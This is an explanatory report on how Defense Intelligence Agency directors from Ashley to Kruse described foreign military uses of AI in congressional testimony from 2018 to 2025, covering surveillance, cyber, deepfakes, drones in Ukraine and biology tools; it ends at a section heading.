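# What Defense Intelligence Agency directors have told Congress about artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

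## The annual statement, and Robert Ashley's testimony of 2018

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the Pentagon agency that analyses foreign militaries for commanders, defence planners and Congress. In most years its director gives one of the congressional armed services committees a public written statement on the threats those militaries pose, usually titled Worldwide Threat Assessment. Most of the statement covers nuclear forces, missiles, terrorism and current wars. The 2018 statement mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in only part of one sentence, but by 2026 DIA judged AI the most influential technology for future warfare.

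The director in 2018 was Robert Ashley, an Army lieutenant general. Ashley (2018), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, listed the users of the agency's work as soldiers in the field, defence planners, the officials who buy weapons, and policymakers. They want to know what foreign forces can do, and DIA has much less to offer on American forces. When Senator Jack Reed asked whether the United States was putting enough money into quantum computing, Ashley replied that he could speak only about where Chinese investment was going. The statements on AI also cover only the foreign side, so readers cannot tell from them who is ahead.

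### How a director testifies

A director's testimony comes in several forms, which deserve different amounts of trust. The most careful is the statement for the record, the written testimony a witness submits to the committee. It has a cut-off date for information, which in Ashley's case was 2 March 2018, four days before the hearing.

At the hearing, the director first gives a short spoken summary. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2018), shows that Senator James Inhofe, presiding on 6 March, asked the two witnesses to keep theirs to around five minutes. Members' questions take up the rest of the time. The senators choose the subjects and the director answers without a script, so an answer can go further than the written statement or be less precise.

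When a full answer would involve classified information, the witness offers to continue in a closed session. Ashley did so when senators asked about the new weapons Vladimir Putin had announced the week before, about sanctions and North Korea's military modernisation, and about North Korean air defences. Members can also send written questions after the hearing. The printed record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Worldwide Threats* (2019), contains 22 of these, seven of them to Ashley. It includes two of his replies, both on Russian nuclear weapons, and replaces the other five with the word "Deleted". None of the 22 questions was about AI.

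A subject's absence from the public text is therefore weak evidence that DIA knew little about it. The agency may have known a good deal about Chinese military AI in March 2018 and discussed it in private. The public statements are better evidence of what DIA was willing to say publicly and how much space it gave each subject relative to others.

DIA's statement is also easy to confuse with the yearly report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the whole US intelligence community. That report is now called the Annual Threat Assessment, but in 2018 and 2019 it too was called a "Worldwide Threat Assessment". At the March 2018 hearing, Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, submitted the community's statement and Ashley submitted DIA's. The two statements differ in scope. For example, only Coats's had a section on climate change.

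### What "probably" means

US intelligence analysts have an official vocabulary for likelihood. It comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards*, which dates from January 2015 and has had amendments since. Each pair of terms corresponds to a range:

| Chance that the judgement is right | Terms |
|---|---|
| 95–99% | Nearly certain, almost certain |
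| 80–95% | Highly probable, very likely |
| 55–80% | Probable, likely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even odds, roughly even chance |
| 20–45% | Improbable, unlikely |
| 5–20% | Highly improbable, very unlikely |
| 1–5% | Remote, almost no chance |

In his statement, Ashley said that "China probably will seek to establish additional military logistics facilities" in friendly countries. On this scale, "probably" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, so DIA allowed at least a 20 percent chance, and as much as a 45 percent chance, that China would not do so. The sentence also gives no date, which makes it hard to ever show that the judgement was wrong.

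Much of the statement does not use the scale. Ashley called further North Korean nuclear tests "possible", a word with no range attached, and he used "could" and "may" throughout. Other forecasts use "will", as though there were no doubt.

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, who had written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments reported that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. The same contributor defined "quite unlikely" as less than 30 percent, a cut-off that is not in the directive. Ashley's statement does not define its terms. The directive's ranges are the best available reading of DIA's words, but analysts did not necessarily have a figure in mind each time.

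### The statements, and two missing years

Ashley gave his statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 6 March 2018. His successor, Scott Berrier, testified to the same committee in April 2021, on 10 May 2022 (Berrier 2022, *Worldwide Threat Assessment*) and in May 2023. Jeffrey Kruse took over as director and testified to the Senate committee in May 2024. In May 2025 he gave his statement to the House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence and special operations instead. James Adams gave his first statement in April 2026.

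The Defense Intelligence Agency's own web list of speeches and testimony has no threat statement for 2019. It has threat statements for March 2016, May 2017 and March 2018, then a dinner speech and two items from May and June 2019 connected with a talk on Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. The list ends with those items.

On 29 January 2019, Ashley appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee with Coats and the heads of other agencies, in open and then closed session. The assessment was Coats's, and the prepared statement in the printed record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2019), is ODNI's. The headline of Thoennes's (2019) article for DIA's news service, *Defense Intelligence Agency director delivers Worldwide Threat Assessment*, could easily lead a reader to think that DIA had issued its usual document.

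There seems to be no DIA statement for 2020 either, and it is unclear why the series lapsed. The earliest statements that can be compared are therefore those of March 2018 and April 2021, and the series has no record of DIA's view of AI in the three years between them.

### One sentence on AI

Ashley organised the 2018 statement by region, from North Korea to Latin America, and then turned to threats that cross borders: cyberattacks, terrorism, displaced people and, last, advanced technology. AI appears in the final paragraph before the conclusion, after new materials, photonics (the use of light in sensors and communications) and atomic sensors for navigating without GPS. Ashley grouped AI with quantum technologies, the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection) and supercomputers as "cyber technologies", and said their rapid development "is enabling new defensive and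 offensive military capabilities".

Ashley's statement contains nothing else about AI, and he named no military use for it. The sentence mentions no country, although the section opens with the judgement that China and Russia pose the greatest threat of turning emerging technologies into new military capabilities. It gives no time horizon and uses no word of probability, since it describes something already happening.

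The grouping suggests that DIA thought of AI at the time, or at least classified it, as a branch of computing, alongside faster machines and more connected devices. The passage does not connect AI to missiles, aircraft or commanders' decisions. Within the group, quantum technology gets more attention than AI. It has its own sentence, in which Ashley wrote that adversaries were giving it priority and that it could provide highly secure communications and eventually break some kinds of encryption.

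Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, featured far more prominently than AI. The statement mentions them five times, across the sections on China, Russia and advanced technology, and mentions AI once. Ashley said advances in hypersonic propulsion "will revolutionize warfare" by letting forces strike faster, further and with greater firepower. A reader in 2018 would have concluded that, among new technologies, hypersonics worried DIA most and quantum second.

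Neither the China section nor the Russia section describes a military AI programme. The China section is long and specific. It covers the reorganisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as well as China's bombers, submarines, new missiles, space and counterspace weapons, and base in Djibouti. It also describes the Strategic Support Force, a new organisation that brought cyber, electronic warfare and space units together. The closest the Russia section comes to military AI is a reference to "bots and trolls on social media", automated and human accounts that spread propaganda.

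Two related subjects appear elsewhere. The first is autonomy, the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a human directing each one. In the cyber section, Ashley warned that foreign hackers might undo US superiority in precision guidance and autonomous systems. The second is unmanned systems, vehicles with no person aboard, which may be steered remotely and need not use AI. Ashley warned that the Islamic State's growing use of drones for surveillance and for delivering explosives posed "a new threat" to civilian infrastructure and military bases.

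A Russian unmanned weapon came up only in the written answers after the hearing. Senator Tim Scott asked for a public assessment of the systems Putin had unveiled, including a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. In his reply in the Senate Armed Services Committee record, Ashley cited a 2015 Russian disclosure that called the vehicle a "robotic minisubmarine" with a range of 5,400 nautical miles. He judged the announced systems technically feasible and wrote that Russia would "probably" find the resources to finish them, which means a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent on the official scale. He did not address how the vehicle would steer itself or choose a target, so his answer is better read as a judgement about nuclear delivery than about AI.

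Ashley shortened the AI sentence further in his spoken summary. He dropped the Internet of Things from the list and said that quantum technologies, supercomputers and AI were enabling new military capabilities, then moved straight to quantum communications.

### What Ashley said when asked

The written statement seems even less substantial compared with what Ashley had told a different committee three weeks earlier. On 13 February 2018, he and several other agency heads accompanied Coats to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Only Coats gave formal testimony, and the others took questions. The chairman, Richard Burr, quoted Coats's written statement that the spread of AI was "likely to prompt new national security concerns" and asked whether adversaries were working to harness the technology. ODNI had therefore already made a judgment of likelihood about AI, though only about a very general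 concern.

Ashley answered first. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2018) records him saying that all of America's "near-peer competitors" were investing in such technologies. At the March hearing he used similar words for Russia and China, and said they were investing because they expected to make decisions faster, digest more information, and better understand what was happening on the battlefield. The March statement includes none of these specific military uses.

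Ashley said that what existed at the time was "more machine learning than it is artificial intelligence". Machine learning is software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written out. He gave the American example of Project Maven, in which the Pentagon applied machine learning to the large volume of video from drones and other aircraft, because no workforce could ever be large enough to watch it all.

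Ashley added that much of the technology was commercial and would be available around the world, so the advantage would go to whoever worked out how to use it. He compared this to the Second World War, when other armies also had tanks, planes and radios, but the Germans had devised a way of fighting that combined them. The argument is sensible, and if he was right, intelligence agencies have a harder job. Judging whether a foreign army has learned to fight with software that anyone can buy takes a different kind of evidence from counting missiles, and Ashley did not say how DIA would get it.

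Another witness, National Security Agency head Admiral Michael Rogers, singled out China, telling the senators that it clearly had a national strategy to harness AI for strategic ends. He also said machine learning had changed the value of stolen data. Five or ten years earlier, he had looked at some enormous databases and doubted that an opponent could extract anything useful from them. He could no longer count on that, and he had watched China and others go after such collections. Ashley was in the room, so DIA is unlikely to have omitted AI from its China section three weeks later through ignorance. The agency may have lacked firm evidence about the PLA in particular, or preferred to keep that evidence secret, but the public record does not settle which.

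At the March hearing, only Senator Gary Peters of Michigan pursued AI, and his subject was propaganda. He asked Ashley to define political warfare. Ashley said it belonged to the realm of information and described "reflexive control", a Russian doctrine from the 1960s that aims to steer an opponent into a decision the opponent believes to be his own. Peters then read from a report by Polyakova and Boyer for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They argued that Moscow's tools were still fairly basic, but that within three to five years advances in AI would let hostile actors undermine democracies more covertly and effectively.

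Ashley granted that there was "validity to the statement" and that tracing such operations to their source could become more difficult. But he argued that Russian meddling in European elections had been so heavy-handed that it was easy to spot, and that the more people talked about it openly, the more they would question what they read. Peters pressed him on whether rapid progress in machine learning would make the manipulation extremely hard to see. In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Ashley begins, "I think there's an AI application", then breaks off and returns to the value of public exposure.

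Peters asked again, this time about the "weaponization of big data". Ashley agreed that it was a threat, then described how his own side could use big data, above all to detect faint early signs of a coming conflict. The three-to-five-year forecast in the transcript comes from Brookings. Ashley accepted it in general terms when a senator put it to him, and that carries much less weight than a DIA assessment.

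Ashley said more in October 2018, at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army. Tucker (2018), in *Defense Intel Chief Worried About Chinese 'Integration of Human and Machines'*, reported for the news site Defense One that Ashley was increasingly worried about Chinese research into "human performance enhancement", including efforts to merge human and machine intelligence. Ashley described neural networks, a form of AI loosely modelled on brain cells, as one phase in teaching machines to think, and "the next step" as joining them to people. This might affect how soldiers think and how long they can keep going.

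Ashley then mostly asked questions about how a democracy would regard such technologies and how Russia and China would exploit them. He expected "hard decisions" for the United States. This was the first time that year he publicly tied a specific line of AI research to China. But the remarks come from a journalist's account of a conference speech, and they included no estimate of how far the Chinese work had progressed or when it might matter on a battlefield, so they cannot substitute for the paragraph missing from the March statement.

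In these remarks, the danger of AI is nearly always that a rival will use it well. In January 2019, ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2019) also warned of unexpected outcomes from reliance on AI, a risk to anyone who depends on the technology, including the United States. Ashley's testimony the year before contained no such warning, and his remarks on ethics that October were about human enhancement. Coats was presenting the collective view of the intelligence community, which includes DIA, and Ashley was at the witness table when he did so, so the difference should not be read as a dispute between the two offices.

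## Scott Berrier's testimony, 2021 to 2023

Scott Berrier, also an Army lieutenant general, gave his first threat statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 29 April 2021. Whereas Ashley had mentioned AI in part of one sentence, Berrier mentioned it in seven parts of his text: the introduction and the sections on China, Latin America, cyberspace, space, foreign intelligence and advanced technology. The advanced technology section still came last before the conclusion.

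### Uses of AI in the 2021 statement

Berrier (2021), in *Worldwide Threat Assessment*, began with a list, much as Ashley had. He wrote that advances in materials, high-performance computing, robotics, AI and biotechnology "will augment" the capabilities of potential adversaries, but not how. The later sections are more specific:

| Use of AI | Who | Berrier's wording | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyber weapons | Russia and China | "will use", no date | Forecast |
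| Collecting and processing information on objects in space | "Competitor states" | "are expected to", no date | Forecast |
| Tracking US defence personnel and activities | Adversaries in general | Present tense | In use |
| City surveillance systems | Chinese companies selling abroad | Present tense, some counts from 2019 | In use by governments |
| "Intelligentized" warfare | China | "seeks to lead" | Ambition |

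Only the cyber forecast connects AI directly to a weapon. DIA projected that Russia and China "will use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapon systems" for offensive operations. Berrier did not define the term, which presumably means attack software that can break into a network, or choose what to damage, without an operator directing each step. Like some of Ashley's forecasts, this one has no qualifier and no date.

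Berrier told Congress that more than 90 countries had improved their surveillance with "Smart City" or "Safe City" platforms. He counted 75 countries with AI technology in these systems and 88 with facial recognition. As of 2019, he said, Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance to at least 63 countries, with Huawei providing "80 percent of the surveillance technology".

These figures are hard to use because Berrier cited no source and did not explain what the 80 percent was a share of. He also listed more countries with facial recognition than with AI, even though facial recognition is normally considered a form of AI. The two numbers may have come from different counts. They appear in the section on foreign intelligence, where he was concerned that governments could automatically watch more people, more often, including Americans working for the Pentagon. In the Latin America section,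 he said Huawei's 5G network and AI surveillance products would expand China's influence there.

Berrier did not mention AI for choosing targets, coordinating drone swarms or producing propaganda. He wrote that Moscow, Beijing and Tehran were using social media to spread disinformation, but he did not connect this to AI, although Senator Peters had pressed Ashley on that link in 2018. He named no AI system in the Chinese or Russian armed forces, whereas for hypersonic weapons he cited the DF-17, a missile China claimed to have deployed, and a Russian test launch in November 2020.

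### China's plans for AI

Berrier wrote that China "seeks to lead the shift toward 'intelligentized' warfare". He did not explain "intelligentized", which translates a PLA term. Chinese military writers use the term for the stage they expect after "mechanised" warfare, which depended on engines and armour, and "informatised" warfare, which depends on sensors and networks. In the new stage, AI would be used throughout the force, including in commanders' decisions. Berrier described leading this shift as China's aim and did not say how far the PLA had got.

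China was pursuing the ambition through a national strategy called military-civil fusion, which Berrier described as openly sharing scientific resources and transferring technology between civilian and defence industries. The strategy "intentionally blurs the distinction" between their supply chains. It also included reforms of the organisations that do research and write military doctrine. The effect could be large for a dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. For example, a program that a commercial laboratory wrote to recognise cars in photographs might later help the PLA recognise tanks.

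Military-civil fusion also worsens the intelligence problem that Ashley's remarks raised. If much of the relevant research happens in ordinary companies, DIA may have no separate military programme to watch.

Berrier came closest to giving a date for China's AI goals when he said the country aspired to lead the world in "emerging and disruptive technologies" as a group between 2030 and 2035. He did not mention the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set 2030 as the year for leading the world in AI. He also gave three dates for the PLA as a whole, without tying any of them to AI: "basically" modernised by 2027, fully modernised by 2035 and a dominant military by 2049.

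Berrier said China's focus on new technologies and its spending on them would "very likely" (80 to 95 percent) be the greatest threat to American technological superiority. He was more cautious about AI in particular, saying that China's heavy investment in it "could increase China's military and comprehensive national power". His introduction used the stronger phrase "will augment".

Berrier also roughly compared China with the United States, which Ashley's paragraph on technology had not done. He said China had reached "peer or near-peer levels in many research areas", but did not list them. He called China "highly advanced" in quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys, and "among the leaders" in AI, supercomputing, biotechnology and some other fields.

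Senator James Inhofe, by then the committee's senior Republican, went further at the hearing, saying that China was "outpacing us" in hypersonics, AI and quantum computing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats*, 2021). The chairman, Jack Reed, had just warned against giving the impression that China was "10 feet tall". Avril Haines, the new Director of National Intelligence, listed AI among seven technical areas where competition needed attention, but did not rank the competitors. Neither her opening remarks nor Berrier's written statement supports Inhofe's claim that China was ahead in AI.

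Berrier told Congress that China's own research, combined with "licit and illicit foreign technology acquisition", had "very likely" put it at the forefront of many scientific fields. In the foreign intelligence section of his testimony, he described how China and Russia got into the Pentagon's supply chain. They used laws that gave them access to commercial data stored on their territory, placed intelligence officers inside companies, hid software in other firms' products and rebranded goods to disguise their origin. He gave no example of AI technology being stolen.

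### Russia before the invasion

The 2021 statement gives a much more modest account of Russian technology. According to the statement, Russia focused its research narrowly on ways to "match, counter, or offset" the advantages of others. Its defence industry could mass-produce weapons but struggled to make the high-tech components that advanced ones need, though Berrier did not mention chips by name. He attributed this difficulty to "severe funding, resource, and infrastructure constraints" on Russian science and technology.

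Berrier did not mention AI in the Russia section either, though he described two capabilities that might involve it. He said that in its main military exercise of 2020, Russia had shown an "improved ability" to combine drone reconnaissance with conventional strikes, and had made more use of automated command systems to speed up decisions. He did not say that these systems used AI, and software can pass on sensor data and orders faster without it. The nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Ashley had discussed in 2018 reappeared as an "unmanned torpedo" that "may be fielded later this decade".

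The forecast about autonomous cyber weapons put Russia level with China. A country that is weak at manufacturing components could still be strong in attack software, which depends much more on skilled programmers.

Berrier also discussed drones in several regional conflicts, again without mentioning AI. He wrote that Turkish drones and air defences had been "instrumental" in saving the Libyan government's forces, and that the Houthis in Yemen were frequently attacking Saudi Arabia with drones and missiles. He expected Iran's military cooperation with Russia and China to consist mainly of Iranian arms purchases, primarily from Russia, which would "probably" reflect Iran's priorities, including drones.

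### The first months of the war in Ukraine

Three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Berrier gave a statement to the House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence and special operations. The introduction reflects the war, but its sentence on technology is nearly the same as in 2021 and lists the same five fields in the same order. The new version changes "potential adversaries" to "adversaries" and "military and technological capabilities" to "military capabilities".

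The open part of the hearing lasted about half an hour, and Berrier offered to skip his spoken summary to leave time for questions. The House Armed Services Committee's *Defense Intelligence Posture to Support the Warfighters and Policy Makers* (2023) records only one exchange related to foreign AI, which was about deepfakes, realistic video or audio made with AI. Representative Stephanie Murphy said Ukrainian television had broadcast a Russian deepfake the day before, in which President Zelensky appeared to urge Ukrainians to stop fighting. She asked General Paul Nakasone, director of the National Security Agency, where the technology was heading.

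Nakasone replied that adversaries' influence operations had grown during his time in the job. He said his agency's researchers were studying how to tell real video from fake and working closely with private companies. He did not offer a forecast in open session. Berrier did not comment, so the discussion included no DIA view on the use of AI for propaganda, a subject also missing from his 2021 statement.

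After the hearing, Representative Austin Scott asked about the size of DIA's backlog of untranslated Chinese and Russian military books and journals, which are an important source for concepts like intelligentized warfare. Berrier answered that DIA had no backlog in either language. That could mean the translators were keeping up, or that few books had been put forward for translation.

Berrier's statement to the Senate committee followed on 10 May. According to its contents page, about two of its roughly seventy pages cover advanced technology, again directly before the conclusion. His spoken summary that day covered missiles, nuclear stockpiles, information manipulation, cyberattacks and economic coercion, but did not mention AI.

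On Russia, Berrier spoke mostly about its army and aims. He said Moscow had underestimated Ukrainian resistance and taken "substantial battlefield losses", but its military capabilities still posed an existential threat to the United States. Haines, testifying beside him, made the comment on technology when Reed asked how well the economic sanctions were working. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee record, she replied that the sanctions and export controls had had a "pretty significant impact", and that controls on semiconductors in particular were affecting Russia's defence industry. She added that "time will tell", as the war was less than three months old.

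Senator Josh Hawley later asked Berrier in writing how long Russia would need to recover from its losses, given the sanctions on its defence sector. Senator Joni Ernst asked both witnesses to name the three or four technologies that the United States most needed to protect from Chinese theft, and she asked for "specific technologies, not broad categories". The list in Berrier's introductions had used broad categories. The record shows only the word "Deleted" in place of all these answers. It does include Berrier's reply, of several paragraphs, about the risks of moving to clean energy.

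By spring 2023 Berrier was blunter about the state of the Russian army. "For the Russian military, 2022 was not a good year," he told the House subcommittee on 27 April. He said the "New Look" army was gone, referring to the smaller, more professional force Russia had been trying to build since 2008. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *A Review of the Defense Intelligence Enterprise's Posture and Capabilities* (2024).

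The war clearly changed Berrier's account of Russia's forces, but there is much less evidence that it changed his view of Russian technology, which was already low. In 2021 he had attributed Russia's shortage of advanced components to domestic problems, and the export controls that Haines described added an external one. Neither of his spoken opening statements after the invasion mentioned the drone-guided strikes or automated command systems of the 2020 exercise, so they do not show whether DIA still thought Russia was good at these things.

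In 2021 Berrier described Iran as a buyer of Russian weapons, with drones among its priorities. That expectation proved incomplete at best, because by April 2023 Russia was relying on Iran for fairly simple drones. At a hearing that month, Representative Ruben Gallego noted that DIA had published a report two months earlier on Russia's use of Iranian drones in Ukraine.

### Generative AI in 2023

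OpenAI released ChatGPT, a form of generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request), at the end of November 2022. Five months later it was a major subject of the House hearing, mostly because members raised it. Berrier did not mention AI in his opening remarks.

Representative Jeff Jackson of North Carolina began by asking Nakasone whether AI would become critical for collecting data and turning it into intelligence. Nakasone agreed and called it the biggest game changer he could think of in his field, but warned that it was no cure-all and that some of what current AI produced was wrong. Ronald Moultrie, the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, said adversaries were "considering or already thinking about" large models and how to use them against the United States.

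Berrier said DIA has to know where every foreign military is, how it is organised, equipped, trained and led, and when and why it would fight. With so much data available, he said, AI was "a game changer for DIA", which had begun to adopt some tools. He offered to discuss them in the closed session. "Game changer" was his strongest language about AI at the hearing, but he did not say what the technology might do for a foreign army.

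Jackson then suggested that AI might help America's adversaries more than America, because it could make up for other weaknesses in their forces. He said the United States, already strong, would make an "incremental gain", while those far behind might make an "exponential" one. Moultrie called this an excellent point and said the country had to stay ahead of China. Nakasone said AI companies should guard their intellectual property because adversaries would try to steal it. When Jackson repeated his concern, Moultrie proposed continuing the discussion in closed session.

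No witness tested the argument in public. It depends on a weaker army being able to use a new technology about as easily as a stronger one. Ashley's 2018 point about learning to fight with commercial technology is a reason to doubt this. An army with poor training and logistics might get little from a good language model. But Jackson could be right about tasks such as writing software or translating documents, where a model can partly replace experts an army lacks. Berrier did not comment on the question.

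The United States publishes enormous amounts about its government, military and companies, while China suppresses and distorts information about itself. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas asked Berrier whether this gave China an edge in AI, since its systems would have more information to work with. Berrier told the House Armed Services Committee that openness did give China "a certain advantage" in researching the United States, but that this was nothing new. He said China had been doing it for 30 years and was conducting "the largest theft of intellectual property in the history of mankind".

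That answer is more about spying than about AI. Michael Rogers, Nakasone's predecessor, argued in 2018 that machine learning had made very large databases more useful. If he was right, information that has been public for decades could become more valuable to China even if China collects nothing more. Berrier did not address that possibility in the open session.

Representative Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA officer, gave the longest list of military uses of AI. She said people in Silicon Valley would name uses including automated target recognition, military robotics, intelligence analysis, logistics and missile guidance. Berrier's 2021 statement omits most of these. Slotkin asked who was responsible for working out what commercially available AI would mean for the American military, and Moultrie pointed to the Pentagon's chief data officer and its research organisation. Representative Cory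 Mills asked about AI-controlled drones together with quantum technology. Nakasone replied about encryption and China's activities around the world, but nobody addressed the drones.

Generative AI came up in DIA's public testimony within months of ChatGPT's release, but no witness in the open session identified a foreign military using it. Haines and Berrier testified to the Senate committee a week later, on 4 May. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Haines said that home-grown innovation was paramount to Xi Jinping's vision for China and would give the country a crucial competitive advantage. Berrier said he believed the threat environment was at its most dangerous since the Second World War.

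## Jeffrey Kruse's testimony, 2024 and 2025

Jeffrey Kruse, an Air Force lieutenant general, succeeded Berrier in early 2024. He first testified as director that March, before the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *DIA Director Addresses Congress at Annual Threat Assessment Hearing* lists AI and machine learning among the topics he highlighted, along with competition with China and the modernisation of a computer network that DIA oversees. The list mixes foreign threats with DIA's own projects, so it is unclear whose AI he meant.

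In April 2024, Kruse gave his first threat statement, *2024 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2024), to the House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence and special operations. He left AI out of the introduction and discussed it only in two pages near the end of the 36-page text. Those pages were more specific about what armed forces want from AI than Berrier's 2021 statement. They also contained most of the argument about computer chips that Kruse repeated in 2025.

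### Questions in the Senate, May 2024

Kruse and Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 May 2024. In his spoken summary, Kruse listed AI among technologies whose "malign use" was growing rapidly. His main point there was that America's adversaries were working together in new ways.

Most of the questions about foreign AI went to Haines. Senator Jeanne Shaheen recalled that someone in the United States had used AI to imitate President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters, and asked whether foreign adversaries were also using AI for propaganda. Haines answered "Yes, absolutely", and added that Russia in particular was using generative AI in its information operations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript.

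Gary Peters, who had pressed Ashley about AI and propaganda in 2018, returned to the subject. Haines told him she was very concerned about deepfakes and cited a fake audio recording that had an effect in Slovakia's parliamentary elections. Peters then asked Kruse what DIA had learned from Russia's information operations. Kruse said he worried less about detecting false material than about countering it, which requires someone to declare a recording fake with enough authority to be believed and then get that message to the public. He also worried about what China and Iran were learning from Russia.

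Like Ashley in 2018, Kruse was fairly confident about detecting fakes, although he ended by saying that detection needed to become more efficient. He was much less sure than Ashley that exposing a fake would be enough.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked Haines about rivals that might not follow American ethical standards for AI. Haines said AI made existing threats more effective and could "lower the cost of entry", giving information operations, cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. She conceded that attention to privacy and civil liberties might slow the United States slightly, but argued that training AI on good, unbiased data would also make it work better.

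Senator Mazie Hirono asked Kruse whether AI could make up for a shortage of trained intelligence staff. He said the intelligence agencies were already applying it, and that DIA and three others were looking at how to link their systems to collect and assess information more efficiently. He offered to discuss "counter-AI" in closed session, presumably meaning ways of defeating an opponent's AI.

### AI in the 2025 statement

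In May 2025 Kruse gave the House subcommittee a statement, *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2025), that opened with a section titled "National Security Threats Expanding Fueled by Advanced Technology". He listed seven developments that were "rapidly transforming the nature of conflict": AI, biotechnology, quantum science, microelectronics, space, cyber and unmanned systems.

Kruse did not say that the order was a ranking, and AI had already come first in a shorter list in 2024. The larger change was that the testimony now opened with a section on technology, ahead of missiles, terrorism and China. He gave no time frame more specific than that innovation would "only accelerate in the coming years".

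The table shows the uses of AI he described. ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the finding and watching of targets.

| Use of AI in 2025 | Who | Kruse's wording | In the 2024 statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support, ISR and targeting, influence operations, cyber, more autonomous vehicles | "States" | "are developing" | Yes |
| Drones in Ukraine | Neither side named | "used widely" since 2023 | No |
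| Generative AI in influence operations | Nobody named | Already in use | No |
| Open-source biology tools | Adversaries | "improve" their capabilities | General warning only |
| Drone swarms threatening the United States | Nobody named | AI and other technologies "will exacerbate" the threat | No |
| Weapons of terrorist groups | Islamic State and al-Qaeda | "seeking to improve" | No |

Kruse did not link any of these uses to China or Russia. The only users he named were two terrorist groups, which he said were trying to improve their weapons with commercial technologies such as drones and AI.

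### Five uses under development

Kruse listed the first five uses in one sentence, which was almost identical in both years. Decision support is software that sorts incoming reports, summarises them and suggests options to a commander. Ashley had mentioned decision support as an aim at a hearing in 2018.

Kruse wrote that AI could make intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) and targeting "quicker and more accurate". A program trained on labelled pictures can search satellite images or drone video for a missile launcher, then pass its location to a crew that can fire at it. Speed matters because the launcher may drive away within minutes. Accuracy depends heavily on the training pictures, so a program trained without pictures of launchers under camouflage netting may miss them.

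Tailored influence operations are propaganda adjusted to its audience. A propagandist can have a language model write different versions of a message for pensioners and students, in several languages, at little extra cost.

On cyber, Kruse wrote only that states were developing AI to "advance cyber capabilities". AI can help attackers search software for flaws or write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. Berrier had gone further in 2021, forecasting that Russia and China would use AI to build autonomous cyber weapons. Kruse mentioned neither the weapons nor the countries, and did not explain why. DIA may have changed its view or just preferred more general wording.

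The fifth use is unmanned vehicles with "higher levels of autonomy". At a low level, a drone holds its altitude while a pilot steers. At a higher level it finds its own route, and at a still higher level it selects a target and attacks. Kruse did not say what level any military had reached, or whether he meant vehicles that choose their own targets.

In both 2024 and 2025, Kruse also said that countries would need software, hardware and data suited to military systems to use AI effectively. For instance, a program trained on ordinary photographs may do badly with grainy infrared video. Ashley had made a similar point about commercial technology in 2018.

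Kruse also wrote that commercial breakthroughs could help "even less capable states and nonstate actors". He did not compare their gains with America's, as Representative Jeff Jackson had in 2023.

### Drones in Ukraine

In his most direct claim about AI in battle, Kruse wrote that since 2023 "AI-enabled unmanned aerial vehicles have been used widely in Ukraine". He did not say which army was using them, how many there were or what the AI did.

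"AI-enabled" can describe several kinds of drone software. In one common arrangement, a pilot picks a target on a screen and software locks on to it. If jamming then cuts the radio link, the software keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it. Other programs help a drone navigate without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored images. In both cases a person may have chosen the target, so the claim does not show that drones were selecting targets without human input.

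Jamming gives both armies a reason to want such software. In his section on Russia, which did not mention AI, Kruse wrote that Moscow was using electronic warfare to disrupt Ukraine's communications and weapons guidance. He also wrote that Russia's use of drones had "expanded dramatically" because they were a cost-effective way to find enemy forces, help artillery aim and carry out strikes.

In 2025, Kruse dated the wide use of AI on board Russia's drones to 2023, but his written testimony from April 2024 didn't mention it. That testimony had discussed Russia's drones at some length, including more than 1,000 attack drones from Iran and a factory in Russia that Iran had equipped. DIA may have learned about the AI late, or may have known in 2024 and kept it out of the public text.

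### Generative AI and biology

In the same sentence, Kruse wrote that influence operations had used generative AI to create text, video, audio and photographs. It is unclear whether he meant operations in Ukraine or in general. He was less specific than Haines, who had publicly named Russia a year earlier.

Kruse's language about biology became more definite between the two statements. In 2024 he wrote that AI and genetic modification had the "potential" to create new threats, and that research on life-saving treatments could also help an adversary develop harmful agents. In 2025 he wrote that several new open-source AI tools for computational biology, which anyone can download and modify, had become available worldwide since the previous year, and that they "improve" what adversaries can do with both chemistry and biology.

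Kruse did not name the tools or explain how they might help. Programs of this kind can predict a protein's shape from its sequence or suggest new molecules with a desired effect. A drug researcher might use them to look for a molecule that treats a disease and does little other harm, but someone with different aims could look for a toxic one. The programs only produce a design, so a weapons programme would still have to make the substance, test it, keep it stable and deliver it. Kruse did not say how much AI would help with any of these steps.

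Elsewhere in the statement, he judged that Russia was "probably" expanding its chemical and biological warfare capabilities and that North Korea "probably" had a biological warfare programme. He did not say either country was using the new tools.

### Drone swarms and the US homeland

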